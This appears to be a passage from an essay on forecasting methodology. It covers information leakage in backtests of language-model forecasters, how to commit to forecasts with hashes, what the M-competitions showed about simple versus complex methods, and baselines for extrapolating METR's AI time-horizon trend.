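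Language models have the same problem on a far larger scale. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". A model trained on text from July 2020 has probably processed both the news of the loan and the next day's reports that the share price soared. If a tester then asks it to predict the price from the headline, a correct answer may come from memory.

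### Testing language models on past questions

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why asking a model only about events after the end of its training data often doesn't keep knowledge of the outcome out of its forecasts.

Forecasters can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from its inclusion in a test. Suppose a test in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could have been settled by 2025, and a forecaster who knows the date of the test can deduce the answer. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and 10% in another. Questions about AI milestones are especially exposed, because so many ask whether something will happen before a distant year. In 2026, a backtest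 of questions about what AI will do "before 2030" can include only those that have already resolved yes, unless the event has become impossible. Testers can avoid this flaw by using only questions for which they could have confirmed any possible answer by the date of the test.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One question in such a data set is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of that data set's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts in them.

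Training cutoffs are approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a Biden–Xi meeting in mid-November once the researchers told it that its cutoff was November. It may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a visit. The researchers recommend leaving a margin of a few months or treating the model's release date as the cutoff.

A model can also match the crowd by repeating forecasts it has read. For example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their reasoning. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving models the crowd's forecast openly and scoring how much they improve on it. They concede that they have no proof that published results would get worse if these flaws were fixed.

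In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often web searches limited to earlier dates still return later information. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. Some sites had updated an old page or shown recent headlines beside an old article, and others gave a false date. Sometimes an omission revealed the answer, as when a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, and the question was whether there would be one by 2024.

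El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, the model scored 0.244 without any pages, almost the same (0.242) with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that leaked heavily. The effect over all questions would be smaller, because they used only questions for which they had found a page with the answer.

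Filters remove most leaks. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimated that 1.65% of their system's search results leaked information about the outcome. Discarding every result their automatic checker flagged barely changed the system's score, but this comparison doesn't account for leaks the checker missed. A manual audit found leaks in 9 of the 421 results it had passed. Their small live test is better evidence because the outcomes were not yet known. On its 64 questions, the system scored 0.100 and market prices scored 0.111, a difference that could be due to chance.

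In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 results still leaked after filtering. Even this low rate can affect many questions. If a system reads 50 results for each question and leaks are independent, it will see at least one leak on about half the questions. In practice, leaks probably cluster, which would lower that share, and many leaks won't affect the answer.

### Stored pages and simulated worlds

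Stored copies of web pages don't pick up later updates or new sidebars. *FutureSim* (2026) replays dated news articles to AI agents, which can open only those published up to the simulated day, and asks 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) has 287 questions and combines an archive with date-limited searches of the live web. In that benchmark, search improved every model's forecasts and brought the leading agents level with market forecasts. Given what El Lahib and colleagues found, how far that gain can be trusted depends on how well the date limits kept out later information.

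Using stored pages doesn't prevent models from learning outcomes from their training data. A question set that is safe for today's models stops being safe for new models trained on later text. Search rankings can also reveal outcomes, even if every page predates them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

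*DatedGPT* (2026) keeps later text out of the training data by training a new model from scratch for each cutoff year, on about 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Text from after the cutoff is measurably harder for such a model to predict, which confirms that it was not in the training data. But developers train their leading models on far more text, so a small model's result, even if free of leaked outcomes, is weak evidence of how well a large one would have forecast.

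A simulated world avoids both problems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gives forecasters a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete, and asks about the state of play between turns 90 and 270. Each game is new, so nobody can have read about its outcome, and the computer plays it out immediately. Unlike real events, the game can also be rerun from turn 60 with one thing changed, such as a civilisation's form of government, to test forecasts of what a decision would cause.

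It is still unclear whether skill at the game carries over to real-world questions. Across 30 models, binary scores correlated moderately (0.43) with scores on ForecastBench's real-world data questions. Freeciv has fixed rules, while forecasts of AI often fail because of something new, such as a different way of training models. Lee and colleagues present the game as a complement to real questions.

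### A backtest of capability forecasts

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of predicting a model's scores on AI benchmarks from either its release date or the computation used to train it. Two predicted the score directly. The other four first predicted a general measure of the model's ability and then converted it into a score. That measure was either the model's Elo rating, which reflects how often users prefer its answers to those of other models, or PC-1, which combines its results on several AI benchmarks into one number.

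The researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. This procedure is called a rolling origin with a growing window. They repeated it for six AI benchmarks and counted errors only for frontier models, those that no earlier model had outscored. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points.

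| Route to the score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than computation on both indirect routes, which is convenient because developers publish release dates but often don't disclose computation. The ranking is uncertain, though, because there were few frontier models to test on and some test periods lasted only two months. Picking the best of six methods on so little data risks repeating the mistake M5's teams made. The researchers went on with the second-best method because Elo ratings were available for nearly all frontier models. None of the six methods simply repeated the latest record score, so we can't tell from the errors whether the modelling was more accurate than that simple forecast.

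The data were also not quite what forecasters would have had at the time. The scores came from a leaderboard that opened in 2024, so models released before then had no such scores when they came out.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. They predicted 54% for models in a simple set-up and 87% for the best available systems. The forecast was for eleven months ahead, and they acknowledged that their backtest offered little evidence about accuracy over longer periods.

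*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) included the simplest method, repeating the latest score, in its backtests, which predict scores one period ahead. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this method had a 45.1% smaller average error than predicting the mean of all earlier scores. But that mean is very easy to beat when scores keep rising.

### How to freeze a forecast

Live forecasts avoid most of these troubles, provided that nobody can alter them later. A cheap safeguard is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the contents. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's *Foresight Arena* (2026), AI agents lodge hashes of their forecasts on a public blockchain before the deadline and reveal the forecasts afterwards. A contest on AI progress could work like this:

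1. Write down the question, its resolution rule, the forecast origin and the forecast.
2. Save the data as they stood at the origin. For each score, record when the model came out, when the score first appeared and when anyone corrected it.
3. Save the method, including code, settings and the starting date of the series. For a language model, keep the exact version, the prompts and every page it retrieved.
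4. Put everything in one file, add a long random string and calculate the hash. Without the random string, a rival could hash every plausible forecast and look for a match. Foresight Arena accepts only 10,001 different probabilities per question, which a computer could try in moments.
5. Publish the hash before the deadline, somewhere the forecaster cannot edit. A trusted person can do the same job: M5's organisers sent ten predictions about their contest to a journal editor five days before it began.
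6. Enter any revision as a new forecast with its own origin, and leave the old one in place.
7. Reveal the file on a date fixed in advance, so that anyone can recalculate the hash. Give the worst possible score to any forecast that its owner fails to reveal. Otherwise someone could lodge ten contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true.

A timestamp proves when a forecast existed, but the forecaster may already have had inside knowledge of the outcome. Entrants who work for an AI developer, or for an evaluator with early access to models, should say so when they enter, and the organiser should score them separately on questions about those models.

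## Simple and complex methods: what the competitions found

The M-competitions are best known for a dispute about whether complex methods forecast better than simple ones. From 1979 to 2000, complex methods mostly did not. A few did in M4. In M5, the winners beat every standard method by a wide margin, but more than 90% of teams forecast less accurately than a simple method.

### Contests that favoured simple methods

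Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the latest figure and the previous estimate. The current estimate is the forecast for every future period. Holt's version also keeps a running estimate of the trend, and a damped version shrinks that trend with each step ahead. ARIMA models can represent many more patterns and include simple exponential smoothing as a special case. Theta makes two copies of a series, one flattened to a straight line and one with its bends exaggerated. It extends the line, applies simple exponential smoothing to the other copy, and averages the two forecasts.

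ARIMA has lost to methods that it includes as special cases, though in principle it should do at least as well. Petropoulos and Makridakis recall that in the 1979 study its average percentage error was 1.4% worse than that of Naive 2, which repeats the last figure with a seasonal adjustment, and 2.6% worse than that of simple exponential smoothing. One reason is that the analyst has to choose the form of an ARIMA model from a short, noisy history. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) contains seven outside opinions of M1 and replies from most of its authors. In one of the opinions, Paul Newbold described examining series on which ARIMA had lost badly and finding that a few odd figures had often led to the wrong form of model.

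MOFC's *M1 competition*, a page from Makridakis's forecasting centre, lists four conclusions that M1's organisers drew. Complex methods did not necessarily do better than simple ones. Combinations of methods did better, on average, than the individual methods in them. The ranking of methods changed with the measure of error. It also changed with the forecast horizon. Simple exponential smoothing did best one period ahead, while Lewandowski's FORSYS, a more elaborate method, did best from six periods ahead. FORSYS usually let the trend fade, whereas methods with a straight-line trend overshot.

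The value of combining was less clear than the organisers' summary suggests. Everette Gardner, who managed information systems for the US Navy, objected that a plain average of six methods was no better than Holt's method on the median error and worse on the mean squared error, which penalises large misses. Two of the six methods were prone to large misses, which made the average less accurate. He also thought that maintaining six methods was too much work for such a small gain. Robert Winkler, who ran the combinations in M1, replied that the average had beaten each rival on 53% to 70% of the series.

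The best published method in M3 was Theta, which is still simple. Petropoulos and Makridakis report that its error was 2.46% lower than Naive 2's and 1% lower than ARIMA's. These must be percentage points, because in a later rerun on the M3 data Theta's error was 13.1% and Naive 2's was 15.8%. Theta's error was thus about a sixth lower than Naive 2's.

That rerun comes from *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020), which tested leading methods from each contest on the data from the others. The table gives the methods' average scaled errors, which compare each miss with a simple baseline's typical miss on the same series. Lower scores are better.

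| Method | M1 data | M3 data | M4 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| M1's best: simple smoothing, adjusted for season | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| M3's best: Theta | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Average of those two automatic methods | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| M4's runner-up | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

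Methods improved over the decades, but averaging two standard automatic methods gives between 78% and 90% of the gain from M1's best method to M4's runner-up. ARIMA is now about as accurate as exponential smoothing because programs have become better at choosing its form, so its early defeats were partly due to how people chose it. The newer methods look slightly better in the table than they should, because their designers had the older data to practise on. On plain percentage error, M1's best method still comes second on the M1 data.

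### M4: a hybrid wins

M4 was the first of the contests in which complex methods clearly beat simple ones, but purely machine-learning methods did poorly. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *The M4 Competition*, report that all six such entries lost to Comb, an average of three exponential smoothing methods, and that only one beat Naive 2. Twelve of the seventeen most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods.

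The winner was a hybrid by Slawek Smyl, a forecaster at Uber. It beat Comb by 9.4% on sMAPE, a form of percentage error, and worked like this:

1. Exponential smoothing formulas estimate the level and seasonal pattern of each series separately.
2. The program divides the figures by those estimates, so that a series in the millions and a series in the dozens become comparable.
3. A neural network trained on many series at once predicts how the adjusted figures will continue.
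4. The program multiplies the prediction by the level and seasonal pattern to return it to the original units.

Training adjusted each series' smoothing constants together with a network shared across series. The smoothing captured the features specific to each series. The network was shared because it needed far more examples than one series could supply.

The runner-up, by Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues, combined existing forecasting methods using learned weights. Their program measured features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonal pattern. It then held back the end of the series, forecast it with seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, and recorded the errors. The program used these results to train decision trees to choose weights based on a series' features, then applied those weights to the real forecasts. A strongly seasonal series could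 get a different mixture of methods from one that drifted irregularly.

Petropoulos and Makridakis contrast the winner's 19.3% improvement over Naive 2 with ARIMA's 1.4% deficit in 1979, but the first figure is a proportion and the second, like the M3 figures, is probably in percentage points, so the two may not be directly comparable. Comb was not the best simple combination available. Makridakis and colleagues, who organised M5, report that the median of four statistical methods was about as accurate as M4's top two entries.

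### M5: a large victory for very few teams

M5's winner, YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, beat the best baseline by 22.4%. That baseline applied exponential smoothing to each product in each shop and added up the forecasts to get the totals. Im used LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. He trained 220 models on different shops, categories and departments, and each forecast was a plain average of six of them. The third-placed team also combined complex models, averaging 43 neural networks.

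Only 7.5% of teams beat the simple smoothing baseline, and only five teams did so by more than 20%. Kolassa suggests using 7.5% as a rough prior probability that a new method will beat simple smoothing. He acknowledges that this may be too low, since some teams probably entered once and lost interest. Still, the result shows that assembling a machine-learning program from standard parts was not enough to beat the baseline.

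Kolassa also found that Im's forecasts were closer than the baseline's on only 58.5% of the series, and that the baseline beat all five winning teams on 19.3%. Im could still lead by 22.4% overall because M5 gave equal weight to each of its twelve levels of detail. The single series for Walmart's total sales therefore counted as much as all 30,490 series that each tracked one product in one shop. The top 50 teams beat the baseline by an average of 40% on total sales but by only about 3% on the three most detailed levels.

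A manager who restocks shelves cares about those detailed levels, but even a better forecast may not change the manager's order. In Kolassa's example, a shop sells three units of a product in a week and can reorder only in packs of eight. If the shelf is empty, the shop orders one pack whether the forecast is four or six, even though four is more accurate.

### What the complex methods needed

M5 gave entrants about 58 million daily sales figures. The series covered the same dates and had much in common, so a model could learn the effects of weekends or price cuts from thousands of products and use them to forecast sales of a product with a short history. Most series in M4 were unrelated. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos doubt that even a few hundred figures are enough to build a complicated model of a single series. They cite a test on 1,045 monthly series from M3 in which the best machine-learning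 method was less accurate than the worst statistical one.

The reason is a trade-off between two kinds of error. A simple method cannot fit every pattern, so it tends to be wrong in the same direction each time. A flexible method can fit almost anything, including noise, so its forecasts vary a lot from one sample to the next. More data reduces only the second kind of error, so flexible methods gain most from a large collection of similar series.

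Explanatory variables also helped. Adding data on promotions and special events to exponential smoothing made it 6% more accurate, and extra variables made ARIMA 13% more accurate. These are the cleanest comparisons in M5, because the organisers ran each method with and without the additions. The evidence for learning across series is weaker. The organisers write that essentially all of the top 50 teams used it, but they had descriptions from only 17 of those teams, and nobody knows how many losing teams used it too.

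### Why averaging works, and when it fails

The bicycle shop sold 127 bicycles in year nine. Repeating the last known figure gave a forecast of 120, which was 7 too low, and the rising line gave 132, which was 5 too high. Their average, 126, missed by only 1. In year eight the shop sold 129, and the forecasts of 120 and 128 were too low by 9 and 1, so their average was too low by 5. Averaging helps when forecasts err in opposite directions. When they err in the same direction, the average is only better than the worse forecast.

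How much it helps over many forecasts depends on how closely the errors move together. For two forecasts without a consistent bias and with the same typical (root-mean-square) error, the average has

typical error of the average = typical error of one × √((1 + r) / 2)

where r is the correlation between their errors. If each has a typical error of 10, the average has one of 7.1 when the errors are unrelated, 8.7 when r is 0.5, and 9.7 when r is 0.9. A bias that both forecasts share stays in the average.

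Averaging can also hurt accuracy when one forecast is much worse than the other, as Gardner noticed. If two forecasts have unrelated errors, typically 10 and 20, their average has a typical error of 11.2, which is worse than the better forecast alone. Weights of 80% and 20% would reduce that to 8.9, but choosing them requires knowing the two typical errors in advance. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, a plain average beats the better forecast only if the other is no more than about 5% worse.

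Estimating good weights is hard. In M1, weights calculated from the methods' past errors and the correlations between them did worse than a plain average, although Winkler later slightly beat the plain average with simpler weights. For *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (2026), König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues asked 129 research teams for algorithms to combine forecasts that 1,182 people made over six months about economics, politics, climate and sport. The share of algorithms that significantly beat the mean and the median varied by field, with the largest gains in politics and climate. The teams were overconfident about their own algorithms. The only feature that helped explain an algorithm's accuracy was its use of earlier outcomes, for instance to measure each person's past errors, and this helped only in politics and climate.

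The same limits apply to forecasts by AI systems. When Alur and colleagues averaged ten forecasts from their system, its Brier score improved from 0.1182 to 0.1140, or by under 4%. For this score, the gain equals the variance of the ten forecasts around their average, which implies that they typically lay only about six percentage points from it. Repeated runs of one system are not independent opinions. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, distinguishes weakly correlated errors, which a crowd needs, from a wide spread of estimates.

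Choosing a method can still be worthwhile despite the success of combinations. In *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, Fildes objected that M4's tables compared combinations with using one method for every series, rather than with choosing a suitable method for each. His earlier work with Petropoulos had found that choosing can work better when one method dominates or conditions are stable. Entrants in the M-competitions often found it hard to choose well because the organisers hid what each series was.

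### Newbold's objection to M1

Newbold called M1 "the forecasting competition to end all forecasting competitions" and hoped it would be the last. He argued that its time series were not a random sample from any population, so the usual significance tests did not apply. He also objected that computers had run 22 of the 24 methods without human intervention, whereas a sensible forecaster would at least plot the data first. He wanted researchers to put their effort into case studies that examined one problem thoroughly.

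Robert Fildes, who had run one of M1's methods, replied that agricultural researchers do not test fertiliser on random fields either. They assume the differences between fields matter little, and revise that assumption if the results look strange. He added that a company with thousands of products cannot study each one. Robert Carbone cited a separate experiment in which expertise, individual attention to each series, and revision by judgment all failed to improve accuracy. Makridakis pointed out that case studies had settled nothing, because when ARIMA did badly in one, its defenders blamed the analyst.

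The replies justify holding contests but don't fully answer the worry about relying on a single contest. Carbone and a colleague reran two of M1's methods from successive forecast origins, producing 1,528 forecasts, each one period ahead. In the original contest, the average error was 10.3% for ARIMA and 9.8% for an automatic method called AEP. In the rerun, it was 9.8% for ARIMA and 10.2% for AEP. Carbone took the small changes as confirmation, but the order of the two methods had reversed. M1 was evidence that ARIMA had no large advantage, but it could not rank methods half a percentage point apart.

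### Do the findings carry over to AI?

Forecasters of AI progress have little of the kind of data that made M5's winning methods possible. METR had measured only 26 systems by August 2026, at irregular intervals, and developers keep many of the likely explanatory variables secret. A flexible model trained on so few points will mostly fit noise. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos add that simple methods tend to lose less accuracy when the process behind a series changes. As a small example, the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data soon proved far too low.

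This is a good argument against elaborate curve fitting, but it does not help us choose among simple methods. The forecasts below all start from November 2026, when METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

| Rule for the METR time horizon | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its latest value | 27 hours | 27 hours |
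| Keeps adding 3.75 hours a month, as over the last doubling | 72 hours | 117 hours |
| Grows exponentially, but the monthly growth rate shrinks by a tenth each month | 94 hours | 133 hours |
| Keeps doubling every 3.6 months | 272 hours | 2,743 hours |
| Each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before | About 390 hours | About 37,000 hours |

These rules are simple enough to compute by hand, yet their forecasts for 2027 differ by a factor of 14. M1's results at long horizons would favour the third rule, in which growth fades, but they came largely from business and economic series, where a growing product eventually runs out of new customers. Growth in METR's series has so far sped up, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to 3.6 months.

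In February 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A no-change forecast for nine months later would have been 12 hours. The older trend, doubling every seven months, would have given 29 hours, and METR's latest estimate for the period since 2023, doubling every 131 days, would have given 51. The outcome was 27 hours. The older trend came closest even though growth had sped up, probably because the starting figure was too high or METR had switched to harder tasks. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that this single result is weak evidence about which growth rate was right, but it does count against assuming no change.

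Averaging the rules, the obvious remedy in an M-competition, should help less here because most forecasts of AI capabilities draw on the same few measurements and so share their errors. If METR's tasks make AI look more capable than it is, every trend fitted to the results will be too high.

The strongest objection to any extrapolation is that the process being forecast may change. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Forecasting principles from experience with forecasting competitions*, attribute much of the difficulty of economic forecasting to nonstationarity, meaning that a series behaves differently over time. AI progress has a particular reason to shift, because AI systems increasingly do the research that produces better AI systems. The last rule in the table is a crude model of this feedback. After one year its forecast is only 1.4 times that of steady doubling, which is less than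 the typical uncertainty in METR's estimates, but after two years it is nearly 14 times as high. Both rules could therefore do equally well in a one-year test, which would give almost no evidence about which to trust for 2028.

A structural model of AI research could in principle anticipate such a change, but the competitions offer little support for using one. M1 contained no causal variables. Those in M5 helped partly because a shop knows its own prices and the date of the next holiday in advance, whereas someone modelling AI research has to forecast how much AI will speed it up, which is most of the problem. In M2, experts' adjustments to the statistical forecasts failed to improve them, but with only 29 series, M2 is weak evidence about how well experts foresee a break. The contests as a whole are more informative about steady conditions than about a feedback loop.

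Emanuel Parzen and Joseph Newton, who entered M1, wrote that for a series "undergoing explosive growth" their program could produce three forecasts, showing continued growth, levelling off and decline. The forecaster and the person making the decision would then choose between them. M1's rules allowed only one forecast per series. An average of the three would have met the rules but matched none of them. A contest on AI progress could accept all three, with a probability for each.

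## Setting the baselines a method must beat

The same baseline does not suit every series. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, contrast coal with solar panels to show how differently technologies develop. Coal prices have moved up and down for 150 years without a lasting trend, so repeating the latest price is a sensible forecast. The price of a watt of solar panel capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, so anyone who expected even a small decline could have beaten that forecast.

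Many AI series are more like solar panels. METR's time horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. A contest in March 2025 could have asked for the figure 20 months later and scored errors as ratios, so that forecasting half the outcome was as bad as forecasting double. If the outcome was 27 hours, a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 27, and any forecast between 1 hour and 729 hours would have beaten it. Entrants who forecast 2 hours and 700 hours could both truthfully claim to have beaten the baseline, although the first missed most of the growth and the second was far too high.

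A no-change forecast is still worth including as a baseline, because growth can stop. It is hard to beat when a score has stalled near its ceiling or when a survey figure barely changes from month to month. But a fast-rising series also needs a baseline that rises.

### Five baselines and their formulas

In the table, y is the latest value at the forecast origin, h is the horizon in months, and g is the average monthly growth in the natural logarithm of the series.

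| Baseline | Formula | What the organiser must fix |
|---|---|---|
| No change | y | Which measurement counts as the latest |
| Constant growth | y × e^(g × h) | The window used to calculate g |
| Straight line on the logit scale | ln(p / (1 − p)) + k × h, converted back to a score | The window used to calculate k, and the highest possible score |
| Slowing trend | y × e^(g × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)) | The window, and φ, a number between 0 and 1 |
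| Median of entrants | The middle forecast, once entries close | Who counts as one entrant |

For constant growth, Farmer and Lafond estimate the growth rate from the window's first and last values alone:

g = (ln y − ln y₀) / m

Here y₀ is the value m months before the origin. The average of the monthly changes gives the same answer because the values in between cancel out, so the forecast depends heavily on where the window starts. For a series that doubles every D months, the formula becomes y × 2^(h/D).

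A constant-growth baseline fails for scores that cannot exceed 100%. If a model family's best score, p, rose from 60% to 75% in six months, growth at the same percentage rate would bring it to 94% after another six months and 117% after twelve. Extrapolating on the logit scale avoids this because it assumes constant percentage growth in the odds, p / (1 − p), which doubled from 1.5 to 3. If the odds keep doubling every six months, they reach 6 and then 12, which correspond to scores of 86% and 92%.

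Faulty tasks lower the highest score a system can legitimately reach. If that limit is 92%, the organiser should replace the 1 in the formula with 0.92, which changes the two forecasts to 84% and 88%. Some evidence suggests that the logit scale suits capped scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the logit scale, the gaps between systems were almost the same on both tests (a slope of 0.976), but in plain percentages they were about 31% wider on MMLU-Pro. Six systems is a very small sample, though, and Costa warns that a cap alone does not justify using the logit scale.

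In the slowing trend, φ sets how quickly growth fades. At 0.9 a month, all future growth adds up to nine months' worth at the starting rate. At 0.98, it adds up to 49 months' worth. An organiser can't reliably estimate φ from a series that has not yet slowed. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons: when only the early part of the curve exists, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The organiser therefore has to choose φ in advance, and the choice is partly arbitrary.

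The median of the entrants' forecasts can serve as a baseline even for questions with no past data. Comparing an entrant with this median tests whether the entrant knew anything that the others did not. Extreme entries hardly affect it. If five people forecast 5, 7, 8, 10 and 400 hours, the median is 8 and the mean is 86. But when most entrants extend the same METR trend, their median will be close to the constant-growth baseline and will share its errors.

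### What worked for other technologies

The closest evidence on which baseline to prefer comes from the costs of older technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, which is the constant-growth baseline with decline in place of growth. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and under Goddard's law, each time annual production doubles. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay and two combinations of the simple laws.

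In a rolling-origin test, Wright's law did best, Moore's came close behind, and the two combinations did less well. The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors out of sample that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws did worse at long horizons, probably because its extra parameter made it prone to overfitting.

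Wright's law's narrow lead is less useful for forecasting than it seems. The test measured how well the law predicts cost at a given level of production, but someone using it to forecast the cost in 2030 must also forecast production, while Moore's law needs only the date. The two laws performed similarly because production tended to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found again that Wright's law had only a slight advantage, and the two laws' errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size. Forecasts of AI from training compute have the same problem as Wright's law, since the forecaster must also predict how much compute developers will use.

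Farmer and Lafond then worked out how wrong a constant-growth forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year's value is last year's value plus a steady drift, μ, and a random shock, n. Shocks do not fade, so a forecast starts from the latest value and not from a line through the whole history. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, estimated from m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead, divided by the square of K, is

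(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets is there because shocks accumulate. The τ²/m is there because the forecaster only has an estimate of the drift, and an error in the drift grows with every year ahead. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K as well. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of K:

| Years ahead | Based on 5 yearly changes | Based on 16 yearly changes |
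|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on data for 53 technologies. They made every possible forecast from five yearly changes, 8,212 in all, and analysed the 6,391 with horizons of 20 years or less. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and a version of the model that allowed for this matched the errors well.

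In "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?", Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in an early year could not have known which ones to remove. The results therefore show how well extrapolating a trend works for technologies that kept improving. Choosing AI data series because they have risen steeply is the same kind of selection.

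Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows gave smaller errors, up to 16 years, the longest window they tested on a good share of the technologies. This supports using the whole record. But Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, in which case including old data would make the forecast underestimate progress. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space-launch costs, bases its central growth rate on data from 2010 onwards because a statistical test suggested that progress sped up then. It uses a 30-year window for its conservative scenario and a 10-year window for its optimistic one.

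### The METR trend after twenty months

METR's series shows how much the choice of window matters. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. They cautioned that growth in 2024 might have been faster than the long-run trend, which doubled every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) later gave doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. The table shows what different baselines would have forecast for November 2026, starting from either 50 minutes or the rounder figure of one hour.

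| Baseline | From 50 minutes | From one hour |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.8 hours | 1 hour |
| Slowing trend (seven-month doubling at first, φ = 0.9) | 1.8 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 6.0 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Doubling every 185 days | 8.2 hours | 9.8 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days | 19.0 hours | 22.8 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 26.7 hours | 32.0 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours. An entrant who had forecast 15 hours would have easily beaten the seven-month baseline and lost to the four-month one, so an organiser who chose the baseline's window afterwards could have made that entrant look good or bad. The four-month rate came closest, but it looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. By ryan_greenblatt's figures, a window covering only 2024 would have supported a doubling time of about six months. Nobody in March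 2025 could have used the 135-day rate, because most of the period it covers was still to come.

The close match between 26.7 and 27 hours is partly luck, since the first figure starts from METR's original tasks and the second comes from newer and harder ones. If Costa's estimate of how much the earlier change to version 1.1 stretched the scale held for the whole period, a seven-month doubling time on the original tasks would be 5.8 months on version 1.1. The forecast starting from one hour would then be 10.9 hours instead of 7.2. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore be a change of scale, but we can't tell how much from the 27-hour figure.

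Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how surprising the outcome was. In their data, technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly drift. A seven-month doubling is a drift of 1.19 a year, which suggests a K of 0.92. With a trend estimated from six yearly changes, the typical error after 20 months would be a factor of 5.7 in either direction, so the range around the 7.2-hour forecast would be 1.3 to 41 hours. The outcome falls well inside that range. K here comes from other technologies, all of which improved more slowly than METR's series, and METR's own data might give a smaller value. Still, the calculation suggests that one large miss is weak evidence against the long-run trend.

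A good baseline also shows how much a forecaster's judgment added. When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, the longest METR time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. If November's 27 hours counts as the outcome, a forecast of no change was too low by a factor of 5.4, the trend by about 1.4 and Cotra's forecast by 1.1. Most of her advantage over the no-change forecast came from the trend, which anyone could have extended.

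### What a structural model must show

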